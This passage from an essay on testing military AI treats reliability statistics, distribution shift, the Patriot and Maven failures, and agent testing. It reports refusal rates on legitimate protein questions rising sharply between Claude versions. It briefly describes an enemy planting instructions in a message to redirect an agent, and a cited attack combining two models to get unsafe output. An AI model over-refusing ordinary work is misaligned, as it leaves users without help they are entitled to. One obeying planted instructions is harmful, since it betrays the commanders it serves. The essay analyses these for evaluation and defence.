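Butler and Finelli applied the same arithmetic to software such as aircraft flight controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Designers have traditionally wanted the probability of failure on a flight of one to ten hours to be between one in ten million and one in a billion. At one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the average time to a failure is about ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see one. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be about 114 years.

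The two NASA researchers also examined whether testers could repair faults as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

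Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the answer that most versions give. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two will very rarely fail together. But people who solve the same problem tend to find the same parts difficult. When the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers could test such a system for 100 years, see no shared failure, and still overestimate its reliability by a factor of several hundred. The same caution seems sensible when one AI model checks another, especially if both learned from similar data.

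Faster testing helps in some cases. If a system receives one input a day in service, and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure falls to 1.3 years. The drone tool could be tested this way, since a computer can feed it images much faster than a drone takes them, but someone must already know what each image contains.

Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues more hopefully in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is compatible with the American result, which concerned extreme requirements and did not rule out measuring more ordinary ones. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically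 justify are "relatively modest".

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, it would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years.

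These figures depend heavily on the kind of failure. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so the corresponding distance without an injury was only 3.9 million miles. The same hundred cars could drive that far in two months. A developer could therefore have good evidence about injuries while knowing little about deaths.

### Choosing the conditions to test

Testers can often learn more by choosing their cases than by drawing them at random. Suppose 20 conditions, such as season, light, altitude and camera angle, might affect the drone tool, and each has four settings. That makes 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations, which would take about 35,000 years to test at one a second.

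Pairwise testing, used in the smaller example earlier, needs far fewer tests because it only has to include every pair of settings at least once. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of settings, or 3,040 in total. A single test includes 190 of these combinations, so about thirty well-chosen tests can include them all. But there are also 72,960 combinations of three settings, and thirty tests can include at most 34,200 of them, leaving more than half untested.

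Evidence from past software failures suggests that testers do not need to cover much larger combinations of settings. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two factors caused most failures, and that nearly all failures involved six or fewer. In one web server, about 40% of failures came from a single value, such as a file name that was too long. If no failure needs more than six factors, tests that cover every combination of six settings will in principle trigger them all.

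Combinatorial methods can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, shows how 13 tests cover all 960 three-way settings of ten on-off switches. *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* (Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) reports that such methods can come close to the fault detection of exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues) measures which combinations an existing test set includes, so an evaluator could ask a contractor how many pairs and triples are missing from its images.

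*Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2012) traces these methods to the statistical design of experiments, in which an experimenter varies several factors according to a plan so that the same trials provide information about all of them. This works if the experimenter has listed the factors that matter and the chosen settings represent the values in between.

Both assumptions are less likely to hold for a trained model than for a conventional program. A program might contain a rule that goes wrong when altitude is zero and volume is low, and a tester can list both factors. The drone tool's errors might depend on a texture spread across thousands of pixels that nobody has a name for. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook lists sensitivity to small input changes as one reason test teams struggle to generalise from AI tests. Good results at 1,000 and 2,000 metres are therefore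 weaker evidence about 1,500 metres for the drone tool than they would be for a radio.

### Coverage inside a neural network

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never run. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network because the program does much the same multiplications and additions for every image. A single picture of an empty field may run nearly all the code. The network's learned behaviour depends on the numbers in those calculations, and code coverage does not measure whether the tests have exercised those numbers in different ways.

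*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a substitute. A neuron is one of the network's small calculating units, and a test set covers it if at least one input pushes its output above a chosen threshold. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that much remained untested. Other researchers soon proposed finer measures. DeepGauge, for example, divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares several such measures, including one adapted from a criterion for testing logical decisions in ordinary software.

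Later studies of coverage were mostly disappointing. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of test sets with the number of faults they revealed and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a weak link between coverage and a network's resistance to misleading inputs. Raising coverage can even make a test set worse. *D-Score* (2023) cites evaluations in which higher neuron coverage came with fewer detected defects and less natural inputs.

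One likely reason is that a network's errors come from combinations of neurons. If each of a thousand neurons can be above or below its threshold, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. A test set can push every neuron above its threshold at least once and still produce almost none of these patterns.

Searching for inputs that raise coverage may still be worthwhile. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that such searches were less effective than gradient-based ones, which calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to cause an error. But retraining networks with the gradient-based method did not repair the faults that the coverage searches had found. The two kinds of search seem to find different faults, so testers might use both without treating the coverage percentage as a measure of safety. Much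 of this research used small image classifiers and is at best indirect evidence about large language models.

### Simulation, search and prior evidence

Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with simulation, staged scenarios and pilot studies. A simulator could produce a million images of vehicles in snow at dusk, and if the system made no errors on them, the upper limit on its failure rate would fall to 3 in a million. That limit would hold for real images only if the simulator reproduced whatever causes the failures.

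Testers can also search adaptively, using each answer to choose the next prompt. Suppose a skilled team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. Kaur calculates that one failed attempt by this team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 random prompts that produce no failures, when the question is whether a model's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. But if the team would break safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure provides no evidence, so a high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test. The calculation assumes that the team's success rates against both kinds of model are known. Testers could estimate them by giving the team some models with known faults.

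Evidence from before the test can also help. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that the drone tool stalls on 1 image in 1,000, and a 90% chance that it stalls on only 1 in 100,000. After 3,000 clean images, the chance of the higher rate falls to about 0.6%. If they had started at 50%, the same test would leave it at about 5%. The starting figure might come from an earlier version of the tool, a review of its design or experience with similar products. But a vendor may choose a figure that favors its product, and a new kind of model may have no close predecessor.

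Researchers at City University in London made a similar point about driverless cars in a reply to Kalra and Paddock. One of them wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that nobody would build such a car without many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. The researcher also warned that "strong claims remain hard to prove".

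### What makes a test adequate

In 2023, the Pentagon's operational testers had not settled how much a passed test of an AI system proves. In slides outlining their research plans, *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Alexander (2023), the office's chief learning and AI officer, listed defining test adequacy for AI among the office's priorities. Alexander also warned that the services might field AI systems before testers could define and carry out adequate tests.

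Kaur suggests three requirements for a test. It must include enough trials to detect the failure in question, its inputs must represent those the system will receive in use, and success must extend beyond the particular items tested. The number of trials needed depends on how many failures the users can tolerate and how often they will use the system, so someone has to settle both before the test.

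For the drone tool, a program office might decide that a unit can tolerate five unmarked images in 100,000. It would then need about 60,000 trials without a failure, from enough separate flights to make the results close to independent. To have the same assurance for winter alone, it would need about 60,000 such trials in winter. If the office had the time and money for only 3,000, it could tell the general that the test can't rule out a rate as high as 100 unmarked images in 100,000. The general could then order analysts to look at some of the images the tool leaves blank.

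## When conditions in use differ from the test

Sixty thousand summer trials without an error would be weak evidence of how the drone tool behaves in winter. A test is representative if its conditions resemble those of use in every respect that affects the result. The less representative a test is, the less a commander can learn from it about how the system will perform in the field. Machine learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for cases where a system in use receives a different mix of inputs from the one it was trained and tested on.

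In the mildest kind of shift, only the proportions of the conditions change. In the test, the drone tool's recall was 93% overall, 58% for vehicles in snow and about 97% for the rest. Suppose that in January 80% of vehicles are in snow. The tool's expected recall is then 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 97%, or about 66%, even though the model hasn't changed. Testers can calculate this beforehand if they recorded results separately for each condition and somebody can forecast the mix. They can't do it for camouflage nets if the test included none, because they have no recall figure to use.

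In war, the environment, the enemy and the operators can all differ from those in the test. Project Maven went from deserts to the South China Sea, according to an interview in The Wire China with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project. An enemy may have faster missiles or better camouflage than the system was tested against. A test might involve only a dozen analysts. By September 2026, more than 100,000 people were using the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of the project (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Some of them will be tired or poorly trained, or will use it in ways nobody planned.

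### A clock that ran for 100 hours

Ordinary software can fail for the same reason. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A battery of Patriot air defence missiles was protecting the air base there, but it did not track or fire at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

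When a Patriot's radar detects a missile, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The radar then processes only what it sees in a small area around that point, called the range gate. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, one tenth has endless digits, as one third does in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the stored value was therefore too small by about one part in a million, or 0.0000000954. An hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second, so the error grew steadily:

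clock error in seconds = 36,000 × hours of running × 0.0000000954

| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

This error alone should have been harmless. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are slow in the same proportion, their difference is almost exactly right. But Skeel found that when programmers adapted the software for fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion in only some of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The computer was then subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the whole accumulated error went into the prediction.

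Engineers designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected crews to run it for only a few hours in one place, then move to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in place, the Scuds flew at about five times the speed of sound, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The range gate's shift is proportional to both the target's speed and the running time, so the faster missiles and longer operation both increased it.

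On February 11, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50%, which takes about 20 hours, but GAO found that officials did not calculate this. They assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a time. They released corrected software on February 16, and on February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

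Testers would have found the fault if they had left a battery running for a day or more and then given it a simulated Scud to track. They could have avoided the wait by starting the computer's clock at 100 hours. More trials of the expected kind would not have helped, because after four hours the gate is off by only about 10%, and every four-hour exercise could have gone well. The Army ran an endurance test only after the attack. Even with a correct clock, the battery might not have saved the barracks, because, as Skeel noted, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

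### Operators who trusted the software

Twelve years later, in the invasion of Iraq, Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, counted eight successes and one probable success. But Patriots also fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The think tank CNAS (2017) identifies the aircraft as a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The US Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, or two in eleven.

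Patriot crews have little time to decide. At the speed GAO gives for 1991, a Scud covers about 100 kilometres in a minute. The Iraqi missiles of 2003 were slower, but their short range also left little time. The Patriot therefore operated largely automatically, and the Army trained its crews to trust the software. The Defense Science Board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of fighting in 2003 the crews faced nine missiles among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

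This mix greatly affects how much an operator should trust an alarm. Suppose a system recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile (an invented rate). In a test with 100 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft, it would probably raise no false alarms, and its operators would learn to trust it. In 2003 the same system would have raised about ten false alarms and nine true ones. An operator who fired at every alarm would have been wrong more often than right, even though the system's error rates were the same as in the test.

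The board also found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and that weak communications with other radars could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly to fight ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air. The incidents involved long chains of failures and the data were often incomplete, so nobody can say how much trust in automation contributed. The board still recommended giving operators more control.

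More control helps only if operators have the time and information to disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Kane and Chaudhry worry that language models encourage it by producing articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. Operators can also trust a system too little. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a pilot in one test by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, switched off an AI assistant before it could help with the flight. Testers who measure only a system's accuracy would miss both problems.

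### AI systems in unfamiliar conditions

In 2021, an Air Force general described a case of distribution shift. An experimental program had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, in which it had to identify several missiles from almost directly above, and it was right only about 25% of the time. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result does not show how much each contributed, although the article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* presents it as the effect of a subtle change.

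The program's confidence was more worrying than its accuracy. It reported 90% confidence, so a user checking 100 of its answers would have expected about ten errors but found 75. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A model usually learns both its answers and its confidence from the same images, so its confidence may stay high when the view is new. If the drone tool had this fault, an analyst who was sent only its low-confidence marks would miss most of the errors.

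Maven's published accuracy figures are also several years old. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024. In those data, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Vision models have improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what Maven can do now, but newer ones do not seem to be public.

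A test that counts the vehicles a system finds would score a correct detection as a success even if it led to a terrible result. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that they were farm workers on their way home, though the US military rejected the survivor's claim.

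Shabibi also examined Somalia, where developers had trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of local drone footage. The training data therefore matched the environment fairly well, but the investigation found that civilian harm rose after Maven's arrival, with no evidence that the system had reduced it. This does not show that Maven caused the rise, because the number of strikes that relied on it is secret, and the pace and rules of a campaign also affect how many civilians die.

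### The war with Iran

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale against Iran in 2026. The platform combined radar, satellite, drone and other data into one picture and suggested which unit should strike each target, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. These figures measure pace, not how many of the targets were correctly identified.

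The pace changes the operator's job. Adding language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media (2026), which also reports Manson's concern that the ability to cross-check targets is eroding. At 5,000 a day, a target comes through every 17 seconds. If a proper check took ten minutes, checking them all would require more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. A trial in which a few officers review 40 targets in an afternoon would not show what happens when the checkers fall behind.

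On February 28, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile struck a school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Livingstone, UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead. A later UN mission counted 157. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound but was walled off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. Preliminary findings suggested that Central Command had used old intelligence that still showed a military site.

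Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike. Semafor's sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who had left the data out of date. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article by Erfan (2026), says Bloomberg later reported that an unreleased Pentagon review also blamed staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The inquiry was still unpublished in October, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. An analysis in Lawfare argues that the fault was in how the Pentagon selects targets, whether or not it uses AI.

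According to all these accounts, old data played a part, so even a perfect result in a test of Maven with accurate, current data could have missed the danger. Testers could instead plant outdated entries in a copy of the target database, run the whole process at wartime speed, and count how many the software and officers catch. The military has since made dozens of changes to help Maven flag inconsistent intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven still cannot correct the databases.

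### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Unlike the weather, an enemy can adapt to the drone tool's weaknesses. An enemy who learns that the tool fails in snow will park there. A fixed set of test images is therefore a poor guide to performance against an intelligent opponent. Suppose the tool finds 99 of 100 trucks, each under a different kind of net. The enemy notices which truck survived and puts the same kind of net on all its trucks. The following month the tool may find almost none of them, although neither the tool nor its score on the test images has changed.

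The fixed test estimated the tool's average failure rate, but the enemy looks for a case in which the tool fails every time. Testing on a much larger sample wouldn't stop the enemy from using a rare net that defeats the tool. Developers can add that net to the training images, but the enemy can then look for another.

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets in Ukraine because they are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, and no published test supports it. Matviyuk thought the technology worked better in large offensives against targets in the open. If so, a good record against Iran's fixed installations would be weak evidence of how well it would work against an army that hides its vehicles.

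Adversarial testing uses the adaptive search described earlier, with a "red team" playing the enemy. For the drone tool, the team might get ten trucks, two weeks and whatever materials it could buy locally. It might report that it hid seven of the trucks with nets costing $40 each. The general would then know roughly how much effort it takes to defeat the tool and could judge whether the enemy could manage it. An average score on stored images doesn't provide this information.

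When a red team finds no weaknesses in a drone's model, it shows only that those people did not find any with the time and money they had. The enemy may have a year, hundreds of trucks and a captured drone to practise on. The red team should therefore report what it tried and what access it had. Its failure is better evidence that the model is hard to fool if the team knew how the model worked than if it could only watch the drone from the ground.

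### How far realistic exercises help

Defenders of testing can reply that these problems call for better tests, such as realistic exercises and red teams, which do sometimes narrow the gap. The Air Force learned that its missile recogniser was brittle when somebody tried a different sensor while the program was still experimental. In a later Air Force exercise, DASH-2, AI tools produced ten plans of attack in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that some of the AI's plans would not have worked, which a test of speed alone would have missed.

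Dhahran is a harder case for this reply because the Army's plan for how the system would be used was wrong. A realistic exercise based on that plan would have had the crew pack up and move after a few hours, before the clock could cause trouble. Testers can partly guard against this by going beyond the expected conditions, for example by running the system ten times longer than anyone intends to. They still have to think of the right condition to vary, and running time may have seemed an unlikely one for a system built to keep moving.

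Part of the problem was already known in 2003. The Defense Science Board wrote that many training exercises had shown that the identification system worked poorly, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it. More realistic exercises would have confirmed that fault again, but they might have done more to address the crews' trust in the software if testers had simulated thousands of friendly aircraft and only a handful of missiles.

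At Minab, the problem seems to have started long before anyone used Maven to choose targets. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note saying the site was a school. An exercise with invented targets and a fresh database would not have tested those layers. An exercise with the real databases might have exposed the problem, but only if somebody had checked the entries against what was actually at each site.

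Testers can also tell users which conditions the tests covered, so that a crew knows when it has gone beyond them. Staying within those conditions can take very little effort. Switching a Patriot off and on reset its clock and took 60 to 90 seconds, and GAO found that doing so every few hours would have prevented any significant shift. The crew at Dhahran needed to know how long the system could run before a restart, and the Army had received the data needed to work that out two weeks before the attack.

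## When the system changes after the test

At Dhahran, the conditions of use differed from those the Army had planned for. An AI system may also differ from the version that passed its tests. Test results describe only the version tested, so if the drone tool's vendor delivers a retrained model in March, last autumn's count of 930 vehicles applies to the previous model.

The most obvious change is a new model version. Developers can also train the existing model further, perhaps on images from a new region, or rewrite the standing instructions that a language model receives before each user's request. Someone may connect a new tool or data source, such as a second satellite feed. An agent with a memory changes as it works, because what it stores can affect what it does later.

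Rewriting a model's instructions can matter as much as replacing the model. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked 19 language models for help with protein design and tried four alternative sets of opening instructions on part of the test. Without any retraining, the refusal rates of three models, from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, varied by 27 to 87 percentage points depending on the instructions, while those of two Claude models varied by no more than 7 points.

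A model's behavior can also depend on the interface people use to reach it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a model version that refused to score a piece of racial pseudo-science for reliability when asked through one interface, but gave it a score of 25 when asked through another. A test on a vendor's public website is therefore weak evidence of how the same version will behave on a military network.

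A vendor that runs a model on its own computers can also change the system without changing the model's name. In a small manual trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspected a silent change in the vendor's infrastructure. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure, and an outside customer can't easily tell which was the cause.

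### Why a new model needs new tests

When programmers patch ordinary software, they change a few lines and can trace which other parts of the program use them. They then rerun the old tests, a step called regression testing, to check that nothing else has broken. If the change affects only how a radar display draws its grid, they have good reason to think that the missile guidance still works.

Retraining can change all of a model's internal numbers, and most of them contribute to every answer. Extra training on snow might help the drone tool in snow but make it worse at finding trucks under trees, and nobody can rule this out by inspecting the model's internal numbers. Suppose the old version found 930 of 1,000 test vehicles and the new version finds 950 of the same 1,000. The new version may find everything the old one did plus 20 more, or it may find 50 that the old one missed and miss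 30 that the old one found. If those 30 are all rocket launchers, the unit is worse off with the new version despite its higher score.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured such losses in small open models. On one set of programming problems, the older versions had solved 43 to 125 problems across the models, and the newer versions failed 10 to 17 of those. An arithmetic question asked for a teacher's weekly earnings from five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. An older Qwen model gave the correct total of $7,425. Its successor gave $2,925, which counts only one weekday and Saturday.

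The older model's uncertainty only partly explained which correct answers became wrong after an update, and no single warning sign worked best across all the tasks and updates. Testers who try to save work by rerunning only the hardest cases will therefore miss some of the new errors. The models tested were much smaller than the ones on GenAI.mil, so the rates may not apply to those larger models.

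*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found similar losses in six families of models that judged whether documents answered a search query. It calls the common practice of switching to a new version without changing anything else "fundamentally flawed". For nearly all the families, one set of instructions led to far more losses than another. A unit that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model may have to start again with the next.

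### Refusals that moved between versions

Weidener and colleagues gave three successive versions of Claude Opus the same 141 requests, five times each. Forty-seven were legitimate questions about ordinary human proteins. Opus 4.5 refused these 32.9% of the time and Opus 4.6 33.3%, but Opus 4.7 refused them 76.6% of the time. All three versions refused every request in the most dangerous group, so the additional refusals did not improve detection there.

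The first update changed the outcome in 6 of 703 matched trials, while the second changed it in 113. The first result would have given testers reason to expect little change from the second update. Earlier results are some evidence of how a new version will behave, since successive versions are often similar, but testers learned how similar these were only by repeating the test.

The cause may have been outside the model. Almost all of the Claude refusals came with the same standard reason, which Weidener and colleagues read as a sign of a filter around the model rather than case-by-case judgement. A vendor can change a filter without releasing a new model, so a customer who retests only when the version number changes could miss the change.

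Newer models can refuse more or less than their predecessors. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer models from several vendors and found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused less, while a newer Qwen model refused more. Its finding about Claude is compatible with the protein study's because the two studies covered different subjects and model versions.

An average score can hide changes that matter to a military user. On the military questions in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku averaged 93.3% and Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 93.1%. Refusals were rare, at 1.7% or less, but they tended to occur on questions about when troops may open fire and how troops must treat detainees. A new version could refuse five more of those questions, and its average score would fall by less than one percentage point.

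### Eight assumptions behind a test

So far the changes have mostly been ones that somebody made. Agents can also change without any new release, and Richard and colleagues examined what this does to established test methods. They went through 26 public documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. For each practice, they asked what it takes for granted about the system. They arrived at eight assumptions in four clusters:

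| Cluster | What testers assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | The range of behaviour has limits, so testers can divide it into classes and sample each | An agent devises its own sequences of actions, and similar requests can lead to very different ones |
| Specifiability | Testers know in advance which inputs the system will receive | An agent chooses its own sources while it runs |
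| Specifiability | The connected tools and platforms stay the same | New tools and further agents can join after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Each step affects the next, and memory can link one run to another |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour with no declared change |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | An agent reorders its priorities as the situation develops |
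| Composability | Results for a part still hold when engineers combine it with others | Agents receive one another's free-form output, which no tester specified |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it | The system changes and acts quickly, and one person may have to watch many agents |

The first assumption can fail even when testers know every unit and data feed involved. In one of the paper's examples, an agent proposes to move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes to move the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who groups both under "unit reassignments" and samples one could pick the harmless move and never see the dangerous one.

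Inputs are harder to control because an agent can follow instructions in a document it was only meant to read for information. An enemy could plant a sentence in an intercepted message telling the agent to ignore a certain harbour. A check of the message's format and length would not catch it.

When an agent changes its objectives, it is hard to tell good changes from bad ones. If it moves air defence to the top of its list, the new list looks the same whether the agent understood new intelligence correctly or misread the commander's intent.

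Richard and colleagues inferred most of these problems from the properties of agents and from descriptions of test methods, without testing any agents. Classified programs may already have dealt with some of the problems. The table is therefore best read as a list of things to check for a particular system. An agent with no memory and a fixed set of tools would put fewer of the assumptions in doubt than one that remembers everything and recruits other agents.

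### An officer who inherits a guess

In one of the paper's five scenarios, an agent for a group of warships combines surface radar, aircraft reports, submarine sensors and allied messages into a single picture of the area. It decides which source to query when information is missing, and maintains the picture when one watch officer relieves another.

Suppose radar picks up a small vessel at two in the morning and then loses it. The agent infers that it was a fishing boat and that it has continued east, and stores this inference together with the radar observation. At six, the new officer sees a fishing boat on the screen, 40 kilometres from where radar last detected the vessel, and cannot tell which details were observed and which were inferred. The agent also has less reason to send an aircraft to look, because the vessel's position seems to be known.

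The agent began the acceptance test with an empty memory, so it had no stored guess to build on. A month later it behaves differently, but the configuration records still list the same model, software and version number. Current practice is to retest when someone declares a change, so nothing prompts anyone to repeat the acceptance test.

Testers could return the agent to the state they tested by wiping its memory at every change of watch. But the incoming officer would then have to rebuild the picture by hand, which is the work the agent was bought to save. Richard and colleagues conclude that an agent with memory can still change after its version is frozen.

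### Fifty steps, and then several agents

Even an agent that does not change from week to week can go wrong during a single long task. Suppose one needs 50 steps to turn a new report into options for a commander, and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps were independent, it would get through all 50 without an error with probability

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605

or about 60% of the time. To reach 95%, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right. Showing that level of reliability for one kind of step takes about 3,000 trials without an error, by the formula for clean runs.

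Real steps are not independent, partly because they share causes of error. Suppose the data are bad in one mission out of five, and the agent errs on 5% of steps in those missions and on none in the others. It still gets 99% of steps right on average. It would now complete about 82% of all missions without an error, but only about 8% of those with bad data (0.95⁵⁰). A tester could not work out either figure from the 99% alone.

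An error also changes the input to later steps. If the agent confuses two ships at step 4, it may carry out the next 46 steps perfectly for the wrong ship. Or it may notice at step 10 that the ship is moving too slowly, and go back to correct the mistake. Testers have to watch the whole sequence to find out which happens. If they check only the final answer, they can also miss an unsafe action that the agent took before reaching a good answer.

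In another of the paper's scenarios, a commander gives an agent a campaign objective, and the agent produces possible courses of action over several sessions. Two staffs that give it the same problem may receive different plans, even though neither has made a mistake. Reviewers can judge each plan on its merits, but to judge the agent they need to know how much its plans vary. Estimating how often it produces a workable plan, to within five percentage points, could take about 385 independent runs of a single scenario.

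The planner also divides its work among three other agents, which handle supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. The supply agent might plan for a brigade to stay near the port until day four, while the strike agent plans for it to move inland on day two and the collection agent sends its drones to watch the coast on day three. Each part would pass a separate test, but the combined plan leaves the brigade inland without fuel or drones overhead. Staff officers might once have caught this while arranging the details with one another, but that check was lost when the main agent took over the coordination.

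Testing a system's parts separately can also give a misleading picture of its security. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination, so the figure does not predict what would happen in a military planning system. But the experiment does show that models that usually resist attack alone can be used together to produce unsafe output.

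Testing the whole assembly is the obvious answer, but it takes many runs. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs. A tester who ran each version only once could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

### What Agent Network's promise would have to cover

The Defense Department's Agent Network raises most of these problems at once. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) gave the project a scope running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The department's AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European Commands, according to the department's June announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The project builds on work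 by Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, and by Lumbra, a newer firm whose software coordinates agents.

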